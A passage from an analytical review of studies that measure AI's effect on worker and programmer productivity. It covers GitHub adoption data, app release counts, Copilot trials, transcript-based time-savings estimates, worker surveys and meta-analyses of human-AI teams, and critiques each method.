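The match's pull request guards against a different error, which arises because people often try a new tool when they are starting a project and about to write a lot of code anyway. A similar timing problem can mislead studies of research papers. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that scientists posted between 36% and 60% more papers after adopting AI, depending on the website. But they dated adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged as AI-written, and someone who is writing more papers has more chances to be flagged. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes simulations and placebo tests in which this method produces similar increases even when AI has no effect.

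Demirer and colleagues ran placebo tests using two products without AI. Programmers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were only briefly more active. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits. Docker itself may make people more productive, and its 2025 adopters may also have been using AI, so 23% likely overstates the bias. It is small compared with the 109% for agents, but almost two-thirds of the 36% for autocomplete.

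The researchers also consider their autocomplete result consistent with the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found in their Copilot experiments. But the experiments counted pull requests, and the GitHub estimate for pull requests is 11%, not 36%. The experiments' interval is wide enough to include both numbers, but an estimate with a good deal of bias could also fall within it.

The timing of the gains is more persuasive. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the period studied, showed no such rise. A burst of enthusiasm at adoption would not produce this pattern.

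The study mostly misses private code. In November 2025, its method identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, although those people did 73% of their work with the agent in public projects.

### Why releases rose so much less than code

Demirer and colleagues favor the explanation given by the bottleneck model described earlier, in which people still have to review and release what AI writes. They fitted the model's elasticity of 0.25 to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The fitted model predicts that autocomplete increases releases by 9%, close to the measured 10%.

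For agents working alongside the programmer, the same model predicts a 9% rise in releases and a rise of about 20% in pull requests, but measured releases rose 20% and pull requests rose 65%. The researchers conclude that agents also help directly with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. If so, the bottleneck is moving, and the gap between code and releases could narrow as the tools improve.

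*AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, calls human bottlenecks "the culprit". The paper is more cautious, describing its model as highly stylized and its parameters as suggestive. The study inferred the bottleneck from the way gains shrink from one stage to the next, without measuring time spent on review, and other causes could shrink the gains too.

Much of the extra code may be long-winded or not worth releasing. The number of lines per commit did not fall, so programmers don't seem to have been splitting their work into smaller commits.

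Releases may also have become larger. If commits rise by 109% and releases by 20%, each release contains about 1.7 times as many commits as before. A count of releases would miss this, even though users might be getting a much better program.

The sample also changes along the chain. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to drop everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, this cut the sample from about 17,300 programmers to 2,800. The release figures therefore omit anyone whose first release was made possible by AI, and these people may have gained the most.

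The 20% figure also combines tools with different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, about 1% among users of Copilot's agent, and almost not at all among Codex users. Differences between the people who chose each tool may explain these gaps as much as differences between the tools.

### More apps, but no more use

Counts of new apps include first-time releases, so they avoid one of these problems. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Monthly releases on Google's Android store recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. The count changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

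Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for iPhone and Android apps and continued an earlier decline for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

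The researchers argue that this rules out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited users, including by giving people apps that suit them better. The shares alone don't support such a strong conclusion. If 50,000 new iPhone apps appear in a month and 21% get at least ten ratings, that makes 10,500 apps. If 100,000 appear and only 14% get that many ratings, that makes 14,000. More apps could therefore be finding a small audience even as the failure rate rises. Some users may have found a better app without spending more time on their phones.

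Flat use has at least two explanations, and Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. The extra apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish apps that nobody has tested or polished. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but hard to find, since search results and people's attention have not grown with the number of apps. In the second case, use might rise later, and three months would be too short to see it.

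### Where saved time goes

Payroll records show whether any of the gain reaches workers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving roughly 3% of their working hours, but the researchers found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, so they concern older chatbots.

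In a 37-hour week, a 3% time saving is a little over an hour. Payroll records still show 37 hours whether a salaried worker uses that hour to finish early, recheck a report or start another. If the worker produces 3% more, the employer may keep most of the benefit. Passing on a tenth of it would raise pay by only 0.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in wages. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that chatbots had not yet changed pay much, but weaker evidence about whether they had changed output.

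Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* describes a randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email and office software. Starting about a year after ChatGPT's release, 66 firms gave access to a random selection of 7,137 workers for six months. Those who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week, a cut of 17%, and worked less outside regular hours. Across everyone offered access, the saving was 1.4 hours. The researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people did. Some of the saved time apparently became free time in the evenings, which would not show up in pay or output.

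At a software company with a mandate to double output, developers used the gain to do more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the average developer's pull requests rose from 21 a month before the mandate to 43 in April 2026, while active days rose only from 14 to 15. The share of activity outside normal hours also rose from 7% to 11% after developers adopted AI. These figures probably overstate the extra working time, because every additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

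Company accounts are even further removed from any particular task. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a J-curve in profitability among large American firms that had built AI deeply into their business, with profitability falling before it rose, but little effect on productivity. Firms that adopt AI early differ from the rest in many ways, so this is weak evidence of AI's own effect.

### Heavy users and usage targets

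A study of Microsoft 365 records from August 2026 reports a larger effect on activity. According to Collab365 Spaces' summary, *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use*, adopting AI was associated with 21.2% more actions in productivity apps and 7.1% more in communication apps. These figures apply only to heavy users, defined as people who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks.

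People became heavy users after they adopted the tool, so a study of them can show a gain that AI did not cause. Suppose AI has no effect on how much anyone does, and two colleagues each average 100 actions a week when they get it. One then receives a big project and rises to 120, while the other has a quiet spell and drops to 80. The busy colleague has more documents to write, so probably uses the AI more and counts as a heavy user. A study of heavy users would then find a 20% rise, although the average across both people is still 100.

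Comparing heavy users with non-adopters doesn't remove this bias, because the non-adopters weren't selected for having a busy few months. Checking that the groups followed similar trends beforehand doesn't remove it either, since they diverge only afterwards. The email trial avoided the problem by also reporting results for everyone offered access. Even if AI caused the whole 21.2%, that figure counts actions in apps, which are closer to lines of code than to finished products.

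The threshold for counting someone as a "user" also varies widely. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that Microsoft defines an active Copilot user as someone who has taken at least one deliberate action in the past 28 days, and a power user as someone who has used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks and averages 15 or more actions a week. A company could report very high or very low adoption from the same records, depending on which definition it used.

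Usage counts become even less reliable when employees have to meet a target. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that introduced an assistant built on DeepSeek's models in March 2025. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month, with warnings and eventually fines for those who didn't.

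The mandate got people to try the assistant, and about 55% had used it by the end of May. But 12% of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged as the monthly deadline approached. The researchers had the full text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or personal and off-task. The company's counter showed only totals, so all of these queries would have counted as successful adoption.

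In July headquarters cut the target to 100, but some branches applied the change immediately, others later, and 15 not at all that year. Gong and colleagues estimate that the lower target reduced queries by 29 per person per month, or 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the number of useful queries hardly changed.

Among the 500 or so sales staff whose results the researchers could see, monthly sales rose by 7% under the lower target. This is probably because staff stopped wasting time on pointless queries, rather than because using AI less in itself makes people sell more, but the time saved can hardly account for the whole 7%. At two minutes each, 29 queries take about an hour a month. For the time saved to equal 7% of a 170-hour month, each query would have had to take about 25 minutes. Gong and colleagues think staff also began to use the assistant better.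 Sales trends in the branches were similar before the change, but each branch chose when to switch, and those that switched early may have made other improvements at the same time.

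## Self-reported gains and time savings estimated from transcripts

Company records show what people did with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. The easiest way to get that figure is to ask the worker, or an AI model given a record of the work, to estimate it. Such estimates often imply far higher gains than randomized trials find. One METR employee appeared to work almost 12 times as fast with AI, and Anthropic estimated an average time saving of 80% across its users' conversations.

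These estimates are large partly because of the tasks they cover. A transcript exists only if somebody chose to use AI, so transcripts leave out work where AI was no help but include work that people took on only because AI made it easy. The other reason is that nobody also does the task without AI for comparison, so the time it would have taken has to be guessed, and any error in the guess changes the result. If a task takes 30 minutes with AI and would have taken two hours without it, AI made it four times as fast, but somebody who guesses four hours will report that it was eight times as fast.

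Self-reported gains can also be small when the question covers a whole activity and not just the part done with AI. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the average time saving across 156 work tasks was 1.9%, and one of the largest was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis.

### Seven people's transcripts at METR

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published an estimate of time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January. For each person and day, Deng divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI.

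Deng used timestamps to measure the time spent with AI, splitting the day into 10-minute windows and adding up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if several agents were running. To estimate the time without AI, Deng had GPT-4o summarise the long transcripts, then had GPT-5 judge which requests had succeeded and how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for them. Deng instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for rejected or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that an agent had introduced. If somebody typed in 12 windows, or two hours, and GPT-5 estimated that the successful work would have taken eight hours without AI, the time savings factor for that day would be 4.

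The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, with a median of 3.9. The published range of about 1.5 to 13 also allows for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on a typical active day and averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else. Deng thinks METR's randomized trials may understate the gain for people who run several agents at once, because the trials had programmers do one task at a time.

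The 10-minute windows can overstate or understate the time people spend working. A single short message counts as ten minutes, but half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing may not count at all. People who review carefully could therefore look faster than they are.

Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken by hand, and another estimated eight more cases from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. GPT-5 was within a factor of two to three on average, and the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But estimates exactly twice as long as the human ones would correlate perfectly with them, and GPT-5's were longer in most of the 34 cases. The human figures were also guesses, since nobody had done the work by hand.

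Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on uplift, partly because GPT-5 probably overestimated the time without AI. It tended to count a task as successful if the user closed the session without complaining, and it could not detect when a new session was a second attempt at a failed task. METR's staff also specialise in the work they do, so they would have needed less time than a typical experienced engineer. When Deng asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made them over a few days, all their answers were lower than the transcript estimates.

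A larger problem is that much of the work might not have been worth doing by hand. One person said they would have skipped about 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated time. The highest time-savings factor among the transcripts Deng examined was 196, from a session in which someone used two messages to ask an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would take a human 13 hours, but few people would have spent that long on it.

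The factor also leaves out the rest of the day. In Deng's example, a researcher codes for four hours with a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of 2.5. If half of the coding was worth nothing, the uplift would be 1.5. The upper bound could be too low because people might gain more from AI tools that the transcripts don't cover, though Deng doubts that this group did.

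Epoch AI, a research organisation, adapted the method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using merged pull requests instead of transcripts. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained more than 24 hours of work, as estimated by three AI judges, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% was only two days out of 101, but the share was even lower in the next two quarters, so the rise is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the judges nearly agreed on which pull requests were bigger but, for a typical one, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also assigned work to the day it was saved, so an engineer who worked for three days and saved everything on the last would seem to have done three days' work in one.

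### From conversations to national output

Deng took the time savings factor from a much larger study at Anthropic, *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025). In that study, Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimated how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

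To estimate what this could mean for the US economy, they matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET, which lists the tasks that make up each occupation. They weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of national wages. They assumed no change in tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They estimated that if everybody adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

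In its May 2026 note on task substitution, METR condenses this calculation into one line. Claude is in regular use for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and an 80% cut in time makes those tasks five times as fast, so the gain is

$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.177$$

METR describes this as roughly 17% more output, and spreading it over ten years gives the 1.8% a year. The logarithm comes from assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks AI speeds up. Other elasticities would give quite different gains, as in Cunningham's model.

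The result also depends on work that Claude couldn't see. An 80% saving cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the task takes 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. If that were typical, the gain in output would be 7% instead of 17%. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they could not account for this extra time and that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings.

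Claude's time estimates were tested on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude did nearly as well as the developers even though it saw only each task's title and description. But the test covered only one occupation and only the time tasks took without AI, and Claude tended to overestimate how long short tasks took.

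METR's main objection is that each O\*NET task is a group of different tasks. Suppose somebody spends four hours a week writing memos, all of them too delicate for AI. After they get access to AI, they spend three hours on delicate memos and one hour producing routine summaries that would have taken five hours by hand. Every conversation with Claude shows a fivefold speedup, so the method counts all four hours as five times as productive. But that week's memos would have taken eight hours without AI, so the actual speedup is twofold. If the summaries are worth no more than the delicate memos they replaced, the person has gained nothing.

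METR would normally expect a calculation based on the old mix of tasks to understate the gain, but thinks this one probably overstates it because of such shifts within each group. How much people shifted is unknown. Tamkin and McCrory's figure also assumes that AI will not improve for ten years, so it could be too high for the models they studied and still too low as a forecast.

### Eight times as much code

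Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports a measure that doesn't depend on estimates. The typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

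In a July 2026 note, Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for the value of a researcher's work. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and code output rises by a factor *M* while everything else stays the same, the simplest model gives

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where *U* is the uplift in value. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

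This model also has an elasticity of 1, but for an eightfold increase in code, the choice of elasticity hardly affects the uplift. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. That would free a lot of time for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers would spend more time coding, so a speedup of about five would be enough. The uplift is 2.7 to 2.9 in both cases.

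That stability arises only because the figure happens to be eight. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Applying Kwa's formulas to that figure gives a much wider range.

| Elasticity | Uplift if code rises 8 times | Uplift if code rises 45 times |
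|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

Even with the eightfold increase, an uplift above 2 depends on several assumptions. Coding must have taken up more than a third of researchers' time before AI, since at exactly a third the uplift would be the cube root of 8, which is 2. Kwa uses a half, roughly the median answer from people he asked, but says he is quite unsure about it. Researchers must also divide their time sensibly and not write extra code because it has become fun.

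Above all, the uplift estimate assumes that a new line of code is worth about as much as an old one. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's early-2025 trial that programmers write 1.83 times as many lines with AI for the same work. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase in output to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the increase, because Anthropic's output rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level after AI was already writing most of the code. The uplift estimate also assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so it is too low if AI also helps with planning or analysis.

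The public programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study wrote about 8.4 times as much code with agents working alongside them. Kwa's simple formula would convert that increase into an uplift of 2.9, but the programmers finished only 20% more releases. This doesn't refute the estimate, because releases can grow in size and Anthropic's researchers do different work.

Kwa says at the start of the note that others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. This does not necessarily contradict Kwa's estimate, because progress also depends on computing power. Under a formula that Kwa borrows, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

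### What technical workers believe

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI had raised the value of their work. For example, it asked how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to three such questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median for speed was higher, at 3 times, which is what METR had expected if people were using AI for many low-value tasks.

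The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents gave all three answers in 2026, so the March 2025 figure relies on a year-old memory. That figure also covers a month when METR's first trial was running, and programmers in that trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

The highest self-reported gains look the least reliable. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had raised the quantity of work more than its value. The last two gave too little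 detail to judge.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have given it too much weight. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

The respondents were fairly consistent. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that they find the tools valuable. METR considers this weak evidence because it used Claude to estimate salaries and some people offered more than they earned.

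### Minutes saved in the UK civil service

Two UK government evaluations from late 2024 show how self-reported savings can differ from observed performance. In the first, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes. There was no comparison group, so the figure depends entirely on users' own estimates.

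*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) covered 1,000 licences. The department's staff also reported saving time, but here the evaluators observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot too. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster but less accurately, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although staff had reported saving time on data analysis.

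The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. Measuring productivity was not a main aim, and the department collected little data on it, so the result doesn't show that productivity stayed the same. Both evaluations tested a tool from 2024, and later versions may handle spreadsheets much better.

### Why researchers still use these estimates

The main advantage of surveys and transcripts is that nobody has to give up AI. The programmers who refused to join METR's second trial can still answer a survey or share their transcripts. Working with AI produces transcripts automatically, so Deng could publish an estimate for January by February. Tamkin and McCrory covered hundreds of kinds of work, from law to food preparation, while a trial usually covers one.

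These methods are also better at tracking changes in the gain than at measuring its size. If an AI judge always estimates twice the time a task would really take by hand, a rise in the factor from 4 to 6 is still a rise of 50%. This works only if people keep using AI for similar tasks. If they use it for more and more work that they would never have done by hand, the factor will rise even if the value of their work doesn't.

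Some of these weaknesses are fixable. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more objectively than the people using the tools. It also wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report, and suggests taking AI away from some volunteers for a month to test how much they would actually pay to keep it. Deng proposes running the transcript method alongside a randomized trial to see whether the time savings factor predicts the measured uplift.

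## What pooled studies explain and leave unexplained

A meta-analysis puts the results of many studies on one scale, averages them, and tests whether features such as the setting or type of task are associated with larger gains. Recent meta-analyses consistently show that people usually do better with AI than without it, but they explain much less about why the gains differ so much between studies.

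### Teams compared with the better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 measured effects, teams on average outperformed people working alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so on average there was no synergy.

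| Experiments | Effects | Team minus better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions, such as classifying an image | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creative tasks, such as writing a text | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision experiments the human and the AI each answered the whole question.

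Whether the person or the AI was stronger mattered more. In a separate analysis, when the AI was stronger, teams were 0.73 above people alone and 0.53 below the AI, so they closed very roughly 58% of the gap. When people were stronger, teams did better than either partner alone, which could not happen if people only averaged their own answers with the AI's. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these teams. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

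The average shortfall is probably slightly exaggerated, because the higher of two measured scores is often higher partly by chance. If a person and an AI are equally good and researchers test 25 people, picking the higher score raises the baseline by about 0.08 on average. The bias is smaller when one partner is clearly better.

Most of the AI systems were also primitive by current standards. Simple statistical models produced 107 of the 370 effects, and another 65 came from mock AI whose answers the researchers had scripted. The shortfall was 0.59 with the simple models but almost zero with deep learning. It also fell from 0.56 in studies published in 2020 to about zero in those from 2022 and 2023. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using an almost entirely different set of papers, they found a shortfall of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), which weakens the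 suggestion that better AI would bring synergy.

The two analyses disagree on some possible explanations for the variation. Explaining the AI's answers made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis, but was associated with larger gains over people alone in *AutoAnalysis*. Teams in *AutoAnalysis* also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of that kind. In one, an AI classified an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the edited summaries were worse than those people wrote by themselves.

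*AutoAnalysis* may contain errors, because AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and its authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step.

### The fake-review experiment in detail

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of the stronger partner with the experiment described earlier, in which teams did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews (69% against 73%) but better than either partner alone at identifying birds. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran that experiment, and the details they report in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* make the contrast less clear.

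Online workers each judged 30 items with a simulated AI, which the researchers scripted to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items and 3 of 10 difficult ones. Its accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, although the researchers told participants it was 90%. If a tenth of the items had been difficult instead of a third, the same AI would have scored 88.5%, so the researchers' choice of items determined the accuracy that the team had to beat.

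Some participants saw only the AI's answers. Others also got a warning on difficult items that stated how often the AI was right about items of that type. The 69% appears to come from the group with warnings. The interval for that group's advantage over people without AI was 6 to 22 percentage points, and its midpoint of 14 matches the difference between 55% and 69%. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not do clearly better than people without AI.

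Warnings also helped with the birds, where the AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these woodpeckers than people without AI, but those who also saw warnings did not. The synergy therefore depended on telling people where the AI was weak as well as on their being better at the task.

A third task, classifying satellite images, fits the general pattern less well. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, far above the AI's 73%, but they did not clearly improve when they worked with the AI. With only about 25 people per group for each task, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

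### Whether people had a chance to learn

Accuracy averaged over 30 items can also hide improvement. On the fake reviews, people with warnings improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review. If they averaged 69%, a steady rise at that rate would take them from about 60% on the first review to 78% on the last, passing the AI's 73% with seven or eight reviews left. The trend comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it suggests that a longer experiment might have found synergy.

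Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, make this argument about the whole 2024 meta-analysis. They checked whether participants in the studies from each of the 74 papers had a chance to learn, in a reanalysis first posted in December 2025 and revised in August 2026. The typical study had one session of 30 trials with no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which people found out the right answer after making their decisions.

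| Conditions | Effects | Team minus better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Overall, the evidence that feedback helps is weak. It is stronger for experiments in which the AI explained its answers, perhaps because feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But the 24 effects with both feedback and explanations come from only four papers, and no study randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

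Feedback may also be harder to provide in real work, where a radiologist might wait two years to learn that a scan was misread. Feedback doesn't always help. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw straight away whether each patient recovered and still believed an AI's meaningless labels.

### Coding assistants in different settings

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 effects from 14 studies of programmers' productivity, including the Copilot experiments and METR's first trial. Programmers were more productive with AI, with an average effect of g = 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58). Most of the models named in the studies are from the GPT-3 generation, so this average describes tools that are now several years old.

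Gains were large in laboratories and close to zero in open-source projects. The table also shows how many effects in Maier and colleagues' list of studies measured time and how many had a higher risk of bias, meaning flaws in the study could have distorted the result.

| Setting | Average g | Effects | Measured time | Higher risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Company | 0.19 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
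| Open source | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the laboratory average is clearly different from zero. Across all settings, effects with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 (−0.29 to 0.45) and those with a higher risk averaged 0.50 (0.19 to 0.80). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Every laboratory study was in the higher-risk group, so the large laboratory gains might reflect easier tasks, weaker studies, or both.

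Maier and colleagues also added the studies to the average in order of publication. The average stayed about the same while models improved, so they suggest that model quality may not be the main cause of gains. That conclusion is doubtful because a running average changes slowly when a few newer studies join many older ones. They also could not compare models directly, because several studies didn't name the one they used.

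### Prediction intervals

The interval of 0.09 to 0.58 shows how precisely Maier and colleagues know the average. It doesn't show what the next study might find. For that, one needs the heterogeneity, which is the variation in true effects between studies beyond what chance would produce. They estimate its variance, written τ², at 0.22. A 95% prediction interval combines this with the uncertainty in the average:

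$$0.33 \pm 2.14\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2} = 0.33 \pm 2.14\sqrt{0.22 + 0.13^2} \approx -0.7 \text{ to } 1.4$$

The multiplier is 2.14 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only 16 effects. For a hypothetical task that takes people 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the interval for the time with AI runs from 32 to 74 minutes. A manager who knew only the pooled average could not rule out either a serious slowdown or a near-halving of the time.

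The same calculation works for the 2024 meta-analysis. The last column shows the estimated share of true effects that are positive, assuming they follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Average g | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | True effects above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | −0.6 to 1.9 | 84% |
| Team and better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | −2.4 to 1.9 | 42% |
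| Coding with and without AI | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 | −0.7 to 1.4 | 76% |

Teams did worse than the better partner on average, but the estimate in the last column implies that about four in ten did better. The raw results are similar, with 44% of effects positive in decision experiments that measured accuracy.

More studies would narrow the confidence intervals but hardly change the prediction intervals, which are wide mostly because true effects differ between studies. Knowing a study's setting would narrow the prediction intervals only a little. Setting explains about 36% of the heterogeneity in the coding studies, but accounting for it cuts the standard deviation of true effects only from 0.47 to 0.38. For a new study in a company, the prediction interval would still run from roughly −0.8 to 1.2.

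### When equal gains produce different values of g

Some of this heterogeneity may come from the scale itself, because g is larger when people vary less, as they usually do on a single short task. Suppose AI improves performance by 20% in both a laboratory and a company:

| | Laboratory | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Minutes to write one program | Pull requests per week |
| Average without AI | 60 | 5 |
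| Standard deviation | 15 | 5 |
| Change with AI | 12 minutes less | 1 more |
| g | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The company's standard deviation is larger relative to its average because programmers there have different jobs. These invented values of g are close to the pooled averages of 0.73 and 0.19, so the gap between laboratories and companies could arise even if AI helped equally in both. Measuring gains in standard deviations probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the laboratory trial of Copilot also found a larger percentage gain than the company trials.

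Maier and colleagues had to use several formulas for g because studies reported different statistics. For some studies that followed projects over time, they divided the estimated gain by the variation across all projects and periods. They note that this makes the effect look smaller, because that variation includes lasting differences between projects, which the original analysis had already removed from the estimated gain.

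A ratio of average scores would avoid the problem of spread. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows that Vaccaro and colleagues used such a ratio in an early draft, then switched to the more common g after a reviewer advised them to give the ratio less emphasis. But ratios depend on the starting level, as the two sets of grades in the BCG experiment showed.

### What moderator analysis cannot separate

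A moderator analysis checks whether a feature of the studies, such as their setting, predicts the size of the effect. Maier and colleagues tested six features of the productivity studies, and only setting was statistically significant (p = 0.005). Six tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, but 0.005 is low enough to remain significant after correcting for this.

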